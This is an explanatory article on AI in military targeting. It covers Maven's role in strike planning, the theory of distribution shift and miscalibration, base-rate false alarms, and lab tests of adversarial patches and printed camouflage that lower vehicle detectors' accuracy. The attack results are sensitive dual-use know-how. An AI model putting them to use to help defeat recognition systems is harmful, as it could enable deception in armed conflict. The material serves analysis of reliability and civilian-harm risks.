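# Brittleness, spoofing and misidentification in military AI for targeting and planning

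## How AI is used to choose targets and plan operations, and three ways it fails

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find military objects in imagery, recommend which of them to attack and with what, steer some weapons in the last seconds of flight, summarise intelligence and draft plans. Most of this software is decision support, which gathers data and recommends targets or actions to people who formally decide. The recommendations can be wrong because the battlefield no longer looks like the data the software learned from, because an enemy has set out to fool it, or because a record in the system is false.

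The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, distinguishes two things called "Maven": the recognition models, which several contractors trained on drone and satellite imagery, and the single display that combines many feeds for commanders. The Maven Smart System is the display and its tools. According to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a soldier can use it to call up sensor data, run recognition algorithms over the images, send a strike request up the chain of command, and file the damage report afterwards.

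Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that about 50,000 people had access to Maven in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, in the first 38 days of the war against Iran.

Four uses of AI meet in this work:

- Image recognition, which the military calls automatic target recognition. A model marks and labels objects such as launchers or radars in a picture or video.
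- Data fusion and recommendation. Software combines reports from many sources about the same place, then ranks targets or matches them with weapons.
- Onboard guidance. A model inside the missile or drone finds the target in the weapon's own camera or sensor and steers towards it.
- Language models, the technology behind chatbots. They answer questions in plain language, summarise reports, and produce lists and plans.

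Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of AI often doesn't apply to another. In one of their examples, bias in face recognition has little bearing on a program that transcribes Russian radio traffic, where the concern is dialect.

### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of joint targeting doctrine, describes the US procedure for attacking it. That edition predates today's Maven, but the software has mostly sped up the manual's steps rather than replaced them.

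Satellites and drones photograph the area, and other sensors pick up radio and radar emissions. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an Army targeting officer describes first-hand how image recognition algorithms search whole satellite images, both optical and radar, for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns and ships. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and developers use those answers to improve the model. Ukraine does something similar with drone video. Its Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, credits its Avengers software with identifying 70% of enemy equipment in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. That figure does not measure how many of the software's detections were wrong.

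The image now has a box labelled "launcher", which analysts compare with the information they already hold. Each potential target gets an electronic folder of linked pages with intelligence, planning and legal information, filed under an identification number from a national database. The warehouse may already have a folder, possibly an old one. Fusion software puts the new detection, any intercepted communications and the stored record on one screen. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, but merging everything on one screen can hide where each item came from and how old it is, a problem that Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) raise in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*.

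Language models work on the same pool of data. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Claude, Anthropic's model, became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other suppliers. Woodcock and Dorsey note that xAI's Grok is now in Maven as well.

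Under the doctrine, an analyst first nominates the launcher for study, and once the folder is complete a commander nominates it for attack in a given period. Two checks come between these steps. In vetting, intelligence agencies help confirm that the object has the function recorded in the folder. Vetting is optional, and an unfavourable reply does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses, reasoning that vetting everything would overload the agencies and take attention from the hard cases. Vetting is the check aimed most directly at misidentification, but it covers only cases that somebody already finds doubtful, so a misidentified target that looks routine may never be vetted.

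The other check, validation, is compulsory. Staff, advised by military lawyers, confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when it may fire). They also consult the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list protects a clinic only if someone has added that clinic to it. International humanitarian law also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. At this stage, software helps estimate collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists such estimates among the tasks that AI now performs or assists. Under the doctrine, an estimate alone cannot determine whether to strike.

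The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list of targets, and planners match each target with a unit and a weapon. Maven can propose these matches and generate courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, when and with which weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The system returns a plan that uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, along with a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a legal officer decide by weighing the risk of losing the target against the risk to civilians, but the software has determined which options they consider.

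For fleeting targets, such as a launcher that can drive away, the doctrine has a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means locating the object precisely and establishing its identity. The Joint Chiefs accept that such targets may be studied in less detail than planned ones, and that coordination and approval may be greatly reduced when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. Armies most want speed against these targets. The Ukrainian ministry says that passing a target by hand from observer to gun used to take 15 to 20 minutes or more. Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven in exercises had matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Probasco also found that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to drop a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each decision would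 get 72 seconds of one person's time. RUSI judges it unclear how closely people reviewed the targets in Iran.

Many precision weapons fly to set coordinates, so any mistake about what is there was made before launch. Others carry recognition software for what manufacturers call the "last mile". Some of these pick the final target within limits that people set before launch. Others take over only when jamming cuts the operator's link, as does a module that the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses a model trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of video, and they doubt that this is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since variety matters more than running time and, as Wood and colleagues concede, developers probably chose the frames with care. Still, a large number of frames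 is little evidence of reliability.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack. The first assessment establishes whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, so a precise hit on the wrong building can look like a success. Klare writes that Maven can also process the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An error in the damage assessment can therefore carry over into the next round of targeting.

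### Brittleness, spoofing and misidentification

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Soldiers using Maven in exercises noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. This case was mild because the algorithm still worked and its users saw the decline. Planning software can be brittle too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system rewarded for following existing doctrine may plan badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

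Spoofing means deliberately giving a sensor or AI system false inputs so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. The simplest example is a wooden dummy launcher in a field, which a model labels "launcher" without anyone having tampered with its software. Spoofing and brittleness often occur together. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the obstacles to Maven's recognition models in Ukraine. Unlike snow, a decoy is under the opponent's control, so they can choose where to put it and change it once the model improves.

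Misidentification is treating a person, object or place as something it is not, whether the error lies in a model, a database or a human judgment. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it.

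Brittleness and spoofing often cause misidentification, but they can cause other failures too. For example, a brittle model may miss the real launcher altogether, which deprives the attacker of a target without adding a bystander to the target list.

Misidentification can also happen without a fault in any AI. Suppose the warehouse was a barracks ten years ago and is now a clinic, but nobody has updated the folder. The satellite image is sharp, the model correctly marks a building, the building matches the record, and the missile lands exactly on its aimpoint. RUSI's analysts think faulty historical data of this sort lay behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and they class it as human error. Woodcock and Dorsey agree that AI need not have created the bad intelligence, but they object to leaving the matter there, because fast software turns old records into proposed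 strikes before anyone has rechecked them. The two views are compatible but point to different repairs. Correcting old records is also a separate task from training a model on more pictures of snow or protecting it against decoys, and neither can replace the other. A reviewer who checks a proposed strike against the same outdated folder will not catch the error.

### Degrees of human involvement

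Human authority over force means that a person has the power to approve, refuse or stop its use, and is responsible for that choice. In the strictest arrangement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack before it happens. This is Ukraine's stated policy.

A person "on the loop" can only supervise and intervene while a system acts by itself. The German firm Helsing tested its Centaur software by letting it fly a Gripen fighter in mock air combat while a human on board supervised. The protection this gives depends on whether the supervisor can notice a mistake and react in time.

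Some weapons attack without a person approving or supervising the attack as it happens. Wood and colleagues define an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time. This definition includes weapons that have existed for decades, such as mines and Israel's Harpy, which seeks out radars. The level of human control can also change during a single flight. For example, a drone operator approves a tank as the target, and then jamming cuts the link. The onboard module finishes the attack, and nobody can call the drone back.

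The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out this omission and think it rests on a mistaken assumption that software which only makes recommendations leaves human judgment intact. Their objection has some force, because human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving has only a minute to decide and, as people tend to, trusts the machine too readily.

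### Evidence and secrecy

Evidence about these failures comes from the theory of machine learning, laboratory experiments, military tests, observation in combat, records of whole campaigns, investigations of single incidents, war games, and studies of people who review machine recommendations. Secrecy weakens all of this evidence. Theoretical work, laboratory experiments, academic war games and studies of reviewers mostly use public models and data, so researchers must argue by analogy to the systems in military use. Armed forces hold the test results and combat records and decide what to release. Probasco left out operational details of Maven because the system is in use, and Wood and colleagues admit to educated guesswork about the more secret systems. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided since December 2017 is classified.

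The military itself may sometimes not know whether AI helped choose a target. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said publicly that machine learning had helped to find them. One strike killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved in that strike, a US Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the official had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

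## Why these failures are expected: the theory of learned recognition

Secrecy hampers theory less than the other kinds of evidence, because the basic theoretical results hold for any system that learns from examples, including those that outsiders can't inspect. These results explain how a recognition model can pass a fair test and then do badly in the field, but finding out how badly takes measurement.

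### What training guarantees

A recognition model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a picture of a vehicle, and returns a label. Developers collect pictures with correct labels $y$ and score each answer with a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average loss over the collected pictures is small.

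Those pictures come from some probability distribution $P$, which covers everything about how they arose: which vehicles, seasons, cameras and angles, and how often each. The model's expected loss under $P$ is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss this is simply the long-run error rate. If the sample from $P$ is large enough, the average loss on the sample approaches $R_P(f)$, a classical result that the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) restates. This is why a test on held-back pictures is good evidence about further pictures of the same sort. In use, however, the model meets another distribution, $Q$, and what matters there is

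$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error on $Q$ as the error on $P$ plus a term for the change in distribution, $R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. Ordinary training reduces $R_P$ but cannot directly reduce $\Delta$, because the developers have no labelled pictures from $Q$.

No algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions, as a short proof in Zhao's book shows. Suppose the training pictures all show desert, while a third of the pictures in the field show jungle. Imagine two possible worlds where the correct labels are the same for every desert picture but different for every jungle picture, so that a given shape under the trees is a launcher in one world and a logging truck in the other. The training data are identical in both worlds, so training produces the same model. The model's output for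 any jungle picture is wrong in at least one world. It must therefore get at least half of the jungle pictures wrong in at least one of the worlds, however many desert pictures it was trained on.

Real jungles are kinder than this. A launcher under trees still looks a good deal like a launcher, and models often do carry over to new places. The proof only removes the guarantee, and leaves some assumed link between $P$ and $Q$ to do the work. A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao sets out, shows what the link has to contain. For a model $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes,

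$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda^*.$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ is the error rate in the field and $\epsilon_S$ is the error rate on data like the training set. The term $d(P,Q)$ measures how easily models of this type can tell the two sets of inputs apart, and developers can estimate it from unlabelled pictures of the new theatre. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest combined error that any single model of the type could achieve on both distributions. Estimating it requires labelled pictures from the field. A good test score therefore establishes only one of the three terms, $\epsilon_S$. The bound is an upper limit, so the field error can be low even when the bound is high.

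Older versions of this theory assume that each input has exactly one correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption, which suits military imagery better. The same blurred shape seen from above may be a launcher in one image and a crane truck in another, so no model can label it correctly every time.

### How the battlefield departs from the training data

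Sometimes the inputs change, so the pictures look different, but the right label for any given picture stays the same. Specialists call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give military examples, such as a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, or one trained mostly on desert that does poorly in jungle. The change can also be less obvious. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany and note that a model that finds flooded buildings in Houston may not find them in the other two.

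Such changes reduce accuracy most when a model has learned a shortcut. Suppose that nearly every launcher in the training set stands on a concrete pad and few other vehicles do. Concrete is easy to recognise, so a model that relies on it will do well in tests. If the enemy then disperses the launchers along forest tracks, the model will miss them even though they look the same as before. Developers may not foresee this failure, because Zhao's analysis of a toy version of the problem shows that when the link between cue and target is equally strong in every training environment, the data contain no sign that the link is unstable.

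Label shift is a change in how often each kind of object appears, while the objects themselves look the same. US Patriot air-defence batteries faced an extreme case in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even one false alarm per thousand sorties would have produced 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

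In concept shift, the correct label for an image changes while the image stays the same, as with the barracks that became a clinic. The image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart, so training on more of the old pictures, all labelled "barracks", would only strengthen the wrong answer.

An opponent can cause any of these changes on purpose. Netting changes the inputs, a field of dummies changes the base rate, and moving a headquarters into an apartment block changes the building's correct label. When the changes are deliberate, $Q$ depends on $f$, because the opponent picks conditions that raise $R_Q(f)$.

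Field conditions usually combine several of these shifts. When a model is moved from a summer exercise range to a winter front, the backgrounds and the proportion of military vehicles both change. Zhao warns against naming one shift and then assuming that everything else is unchanged, since each remedy depends on the part assumed to be unchanged.

### Why stated confidence can stay high

It would matter less that a model errs on unfamiliar inputs if its confidence dropped whenever it did. Often it doesn't, and part of the reason is in how the percentage arises. The last layer of a typical classifier produces one score $z_k$ for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

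$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model with three classes, launcher, fuel truck and bus, gives a picture scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these into percentages, with 97.6% for "launcher". If a strange picture scored ten points lower in every class, at −4, −8 and −9, "launcher" would still get 97.6%, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Low scores in every class might indicate that the picture resembles nothing in the training set, but the percentages would not show this. The percentages must also add up to 100, so the model has to classify a combine harvester as a launcher, a fuel truck or a bus. Developers can add an "other" class, but the model learns it only from the examples they thought to include. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) describe the output of a system that meets a scene fitting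 no known pattern as "knowledgeless, baseless guidance".

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the detections it marks "90%" are correct. But calibration is also an average over a distribution, so a model calibrated on $P$ may be badly miscalibrated on $Q$. Defense One reported one such gap in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, about an experimental program whose actual success rate was closer to 25%.

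### An opponent who searches for the errors

Researchers have a precise definition for the worst input that an opponent could supply. In the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker starts from a real input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the change

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

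where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The altered input $x+\delta^*$ is an adversarial example. With the most common way of measuring size, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and researchers usually choose $\varepsilon$ so small that a person sees no difference. In practice attackers seldom find the exact maximum, and any permitted change that flips the label will serve.

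A simplified model shows how an invisible change to an image can cause a misidentification. In this model, the score for "launcher" is a weighted sum of a million pixels, with each weight either +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one step mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel one step in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 1,000. Neural networks aren't weighted sums, but they behave roughly like them for small changes to the input, and the simplest attack that Mądry and colleagues describe uses this same method. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform against noise chosen by an attacker.

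Robustness to such attacks calls for a different average from the one that ordinary training reduces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial risk is the average loss when each input is replaced by its worst permitted version. Mądry and colleagues train networks to make it small. Where the worst-case loss on an input is small, no permitted change to that input can fool the model. This guarantee covers only permitted changes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines these as all changes smaller than $\varepsilon$, which excludes a tarpaulin over a launcher.

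A model's error rate can be much higher in war than in an ordinary test, because in war an enemy gains from the model's errors and can cause them deliberately. Suppose the model gets 1% of the test images wrong. An enemy who finds one paint scheme that falls within that 1% can put it on every launcher, and the error rate on launchers may then approach 100% even though the model hasn't changed. The enemy can also watch what gets hit and try again. It has also been shaping the training data all along, because armed forces work hardest to hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, as Probasco and colleagues observe. Jatho and Kroll note that none of this is new to warfare, which has had organised camouflage for centuries.

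The enemy can rarely inspect the model or see its scores, and it can't edit pixels inside someone else's camera. Its paint and netting also have to work from many angles and in the rain. Keeping the model secret is only a partial defence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how attackers build a substitute model, design an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real target. Attackers don't always need mathematics, either. In a civilian case that NIST cites, people evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking or blurring their images.

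### Rare targets and false alarms

Even without an opponent or a change in the weather, a good recogniser produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and that it detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It would flag 90 launchers and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. Precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, would be 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

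In general, if targets make up a share $\pi$ of the objects examined, $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}.$$

If bad weather cuts the detection rate to 60% and doubles the false positive rate to 10%, the software flags 60 launchers and 990 other vehicles, and precision falls to about 6%.

A test can hide all this. If half the vehicles in the test set are launchers, the fair-weather model's precision is 95%, although the same detection and false-positive rates give 15% in the field. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The model labels 95% of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flags anything would label 99% correctly.

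Widening the search can produce more mistakes and also lower precision. If launchers are equally common everywhere, precision stays at 15% while the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, reaching 49,500 wrongly flagged vehicles in a million. But an enemy has a limited number of launchers, and if the wider area still contains only 100, precision also falls sharply.

| Vehicles examined | Conditions | Launchers flagged (of 100) | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
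|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fair | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10,000 | Bad weather | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| 100,000 | Fair | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | Fair | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

People are supposed to weed out the errors before a flag leads to a strike. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the rate army leaders hoped to reach with Maven, a cell would need 35 minutes to get through the 585 flags in the first row and 50 hours to get through those in the last.

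Militaries also rarely search at random, which is the best objection to this calculation. If an intercepted radio message narrows the search to 200 vehicles that include 20 launchers, the fair-weather model flags 18 launchers and 9 other vehicles, so its precision is 67%. The improvement comes entirely from the intercept. Without such a cue, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the assumed rate, to reach 90% precision among the original 10,000 vehicles.

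### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Engineers' most direct response to these problems is to add training data. If a system fails in jungle because it was trained without pictures of jungle, adding them closes that gap, and very broad training leaves fewer settings unfamiliar. Developers can also train for the worst case among known conditions instead of the average, so that good results in summer don't hide bad ones in winter. Zhao cautions that this protects only the conditions represented in the data. Simulation can supply some of the missing data, and Probasco and colleagues think it works best for things with well-understood physics, such as tanks, missiles and ships.

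Developers cannot photograph equipment that an enemy has kept hidden, and old pictures, however many, cannot show that a building has since changed its use. Jatho and Kroll report that training on one kind of image distortion, such as electrical noise, could bring a model up to human performance on that distortion without helping it on others. Developers can also train on adversarial examples, which NIST counts among the few defences that have held up. This training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and it covers the attacks the developers anticipated.

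Adding sensors can reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. Suppose a second sensor has the same 90% and 5% rates, its errors are independent of the first's, and the software flags a vehicle only when both agree. It then flags 81 launchers and about 25 other vehicles, which raises precision from 15% to 77% but misses nine more launchers. If the second sensor errs on exactly the same vehicles as the first, precision stays at 15%. Sensors can share errors because foliage can hamper several of them at once, and a good decoy may have both a heater inside and a metal skin to reflect radar.

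NIST reports that a single model that takes in all the sensor data is not robust just because the data are redundant. It also reports that an attack on one type of input can be enough to mislead such a model, and that researchers have built attacks on several types at once. Jatho and Kroll call the net effect of adding sensors an open question, since extra sensors make the deceiver's job harder but also provide more inputs to manipulate.

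Calibration corrects the percentages without changing the labels. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing 6, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in "launcher" from 97.6% to 82%, but the answer is still "launcher". More accurate percentages help an analyst decide which detections to check first. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from everyday photographs to mammograms, and tested them under realistic changes of place, population and equipment. Averaging several models helped, as did starting from a foundation model (a general model that has already learned from a very large collection of images). For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration data also helped. However, better calibration on changed data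 often meant worse calibration on familiar data, so a developer has to decide which to favour before knowing where the system will be used. None of the eight tasks was military, but there is no obvious reason why the same trade-off wouldn't apply to military images.

The last remedy is abstention, in which the system declines to label an input and passes it to a person. It needs a signal that the input is unfamiliar. The energy score, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, is a better signal than softmax because it keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. It is about −6 for the scores 6, 2 and 1, and about +4 for the strange picture, whose scores are each ten points lower. A system that abstains when the energy is above zero would label the first picture and refer the second.

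That threshold is hard to set. A cautious setting may send nearly everything to the analysts in bad weather, when they are likely to need the software most. A drone that has lost its link cannot refer cases to anyone, so if its onboard model abstains, the drone has to break off the attack.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't catch every error, because a model can also misidentify inputs that look familiar. A well-made decoy resembles the launchers in the training set, and a clinic in an old barracks looks like any other building. Theoretical results suggest that a general detector for such cases is unlikely. NIST cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and another result that rules out reliable detection where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Referring the case to a person helps only if that person has information the model lacked,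 such as a recent on-the-ground report that the barracks now houses patients.

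## Laboratory attacks and reliability tests on recognition systems

There are good theoretical reasons to expect that an enemy can find inputs on which a recognition model fails, but only experiments can show how many of those inputs still work when printed, taken outdoors and filmed from above. Results so far range from near-total success to no detectable effect, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

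An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input will cause the most error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. An attacker without even that access must design the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. A fair test of a pattern stuck to a vehicle's roof compares it with an ordinary pattern of the same size, because anything placed there hides part of the vehicle.

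Nearly all of these experiments use public models and data, so they can show that an attack works in principle and which conditions weaken it, but not how often a fielded weapon would fail. The failure rate in the field could be lower than in the experiments, since a fielded system may be better defended and a real enemy seldom has white-box access. It could also be higher, since an enemy at war can keep trying for months.

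### Hiding vehicles from overhead cameras

An adversarial patch is a pattern tuned by computer to make a model miss or mislabel whatever carries it. A patch is conspicuous, unlike the invisible pixel changes of most adversarial examples, but the attacker needs no access to the camera because the patch alters the scene rather than the image file.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used white-box access to attack YOLOv3, a public detector from 2018 that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They mainly measured how far a patch lowered the detector's confidence, but they also reported average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Digitally pasting a designed patch onto each car's roof lowered average precision from 56% on clean images to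 6%. A random patch of the same size lowered it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from the patch's design.

They also tried strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. Filmed from about 40 metres up, printed roof patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal, while the strips left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee attribute this to the strips having to lie in just the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. When a drone filmed from about 60 metres, the roof patch left confidence at 21%, 51% or 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light.

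A detector can lose confidence and still report a car. Suppose it normally scores a car at 0.95 and reports anything above 0.5. If confidence falls to 21% of normal, the score is 0.20 and the detector misses the car. If it falls to 75%, the score is 0.71 and the detector still reports the car. The outdoor results also lack the random-patch comparison that was revealing in the digital test. Woo and Lee cite an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2022) in the caption to the outdoor results, so the results may not be new measurements.

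Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) report a stricter test in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Most patch designers let the computer choose any colour and consider printing only afterwards. Shrestha and colleagues first printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, found that the printer's palette was about 46% less vivid than designers usually assume, and restricted the patch to colours the printer could reproduce. They tested it on eleven models in a simulated city, using 2,534 views of three vehicles. They had white-box access to two of the models, and counted a success only when a model failed to detect a vehicle that it had detected in the clean image.

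Some of the eleven were segmentation models, which outline an object pixel by pixel. Compared with an ordinary printed design of the same size, the patch raised the failure rate of six of these models by between 2 and 60 percentage points. The 60-point rise came from a model that had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. On the four detectors, which draw a box around each object, the rise never exceeded 2.6 points. Even the detector the patch was designed against lost only 5.1% of vehicles, compared with 3.4% for the ordinary design.

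The choice of baseline may still make the patch look more effective than it is. On the segmentation model used in its design, the patch succeeded 12.7% of the time and the ordinary design 0.1%, but a plain grey square succeeded 8.2% of the time.

The patches' weakness comes mainly from having to work on every vehicle and from every height and angle, rather than from the method. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 of the images, and every patch succeeded. When they also lifted the printing limits, these patches wiped out 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single printable patch for all vehicles, heights and angles wiped out 3%. A published picture of a vehicle vanishing is therefore weak evidence unless the same patch also works on other pictures.

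### Distance, angle and light

Patches fail at a distance mainly because they blur. In the simulated camera, a patch two metres wide seen from 40 metres up is about 36 pixels across. A computer designed the patch as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured squares, so each pixel blends about seven squares in each direction. At twice the height, the patch would be 18 pixels across. Limiting the patch to colours the printer could produce had a less predictable effect. Compared with an unrestricted palette, it made the patch stronger against three of the six segmentation models and weaker against two of the four detectors.

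When viewed from nearly straight above, the patch fooled the segmentation model it was designed for 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, and 4% above 50 metres. Its success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light had less effect, with success rates of 17% in the morning and 11% in the evening.

These heights apply to one small camera with a wide lens. The effect depends on the number of pixels on the vehicle, and a military drone with a long lens may capture as many from several kilometres away. The finding that patches work best on sharp images should hold for other cameras. This gives a human reviewer some chance of spotting a patch, because something odd on the roof is also easier to see in a sharp image.

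Shrestha and colleagues then printed the patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. Scaling down the vehicle and the distance together keeps the number of pixels the same. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the patch never hid the vehicle from the detector. With no successes in $n$ tries, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

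$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which for 21 tries is 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test could not tell a patch that works as simulated from one that doesn't work at all. Doing so would take around a hundred pairs. The patch did succeed once, in a photograph from closer range that fell outside the comparison. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating their bound as a result about full-size vehicles outdoors. They read Woo and Lee's work as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical attacks, whereas Woo and Lee themselves stress that their patches still worked when printed. The outdoor numbers support both readings, since the patches kept much of their effect but the best digital design became the worse one.

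Patterns that cover the whole vehicle do better, at least at close range. Lou, Liang and colleagues (*R-PGA*, 2026) printed their own camouflage and five earlier designs as stickers for a 1:24 toy car. They took about 1,200 photographs of each design from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres for a real car. The target was again YOLOv3, and they had white-box access to it. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, so a lower number means better camouflage.

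| Pattern | Simulation | Printed, all lighting | Printed, normal light | Printed, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| R-PGA | 2% | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| GRAC | 11% | 63% | 45% | 82% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 12% | 35% | 22% | 45% |
| GCAC | 15% | 56% | 23% | 82% |
| DTA | 19% | 83% | 80% | 91% |
| ACTIVE | 35% | 33% | 24% | 40% |

Results in simulation were a poor guide to results in print. GRAC had the second-best result of the six in simulation but the second-worst on the toy car, while ACTIVE rose from last to second. GCAC worked well in normal light but had almost no effect in low light. The comparison deserves some caution because Lou and colleagues designed R-PGA themselves and did not include a random pattern as a baseline. Still, the drop from 91% to 28% is large and held up reasonably well under three levels of light.

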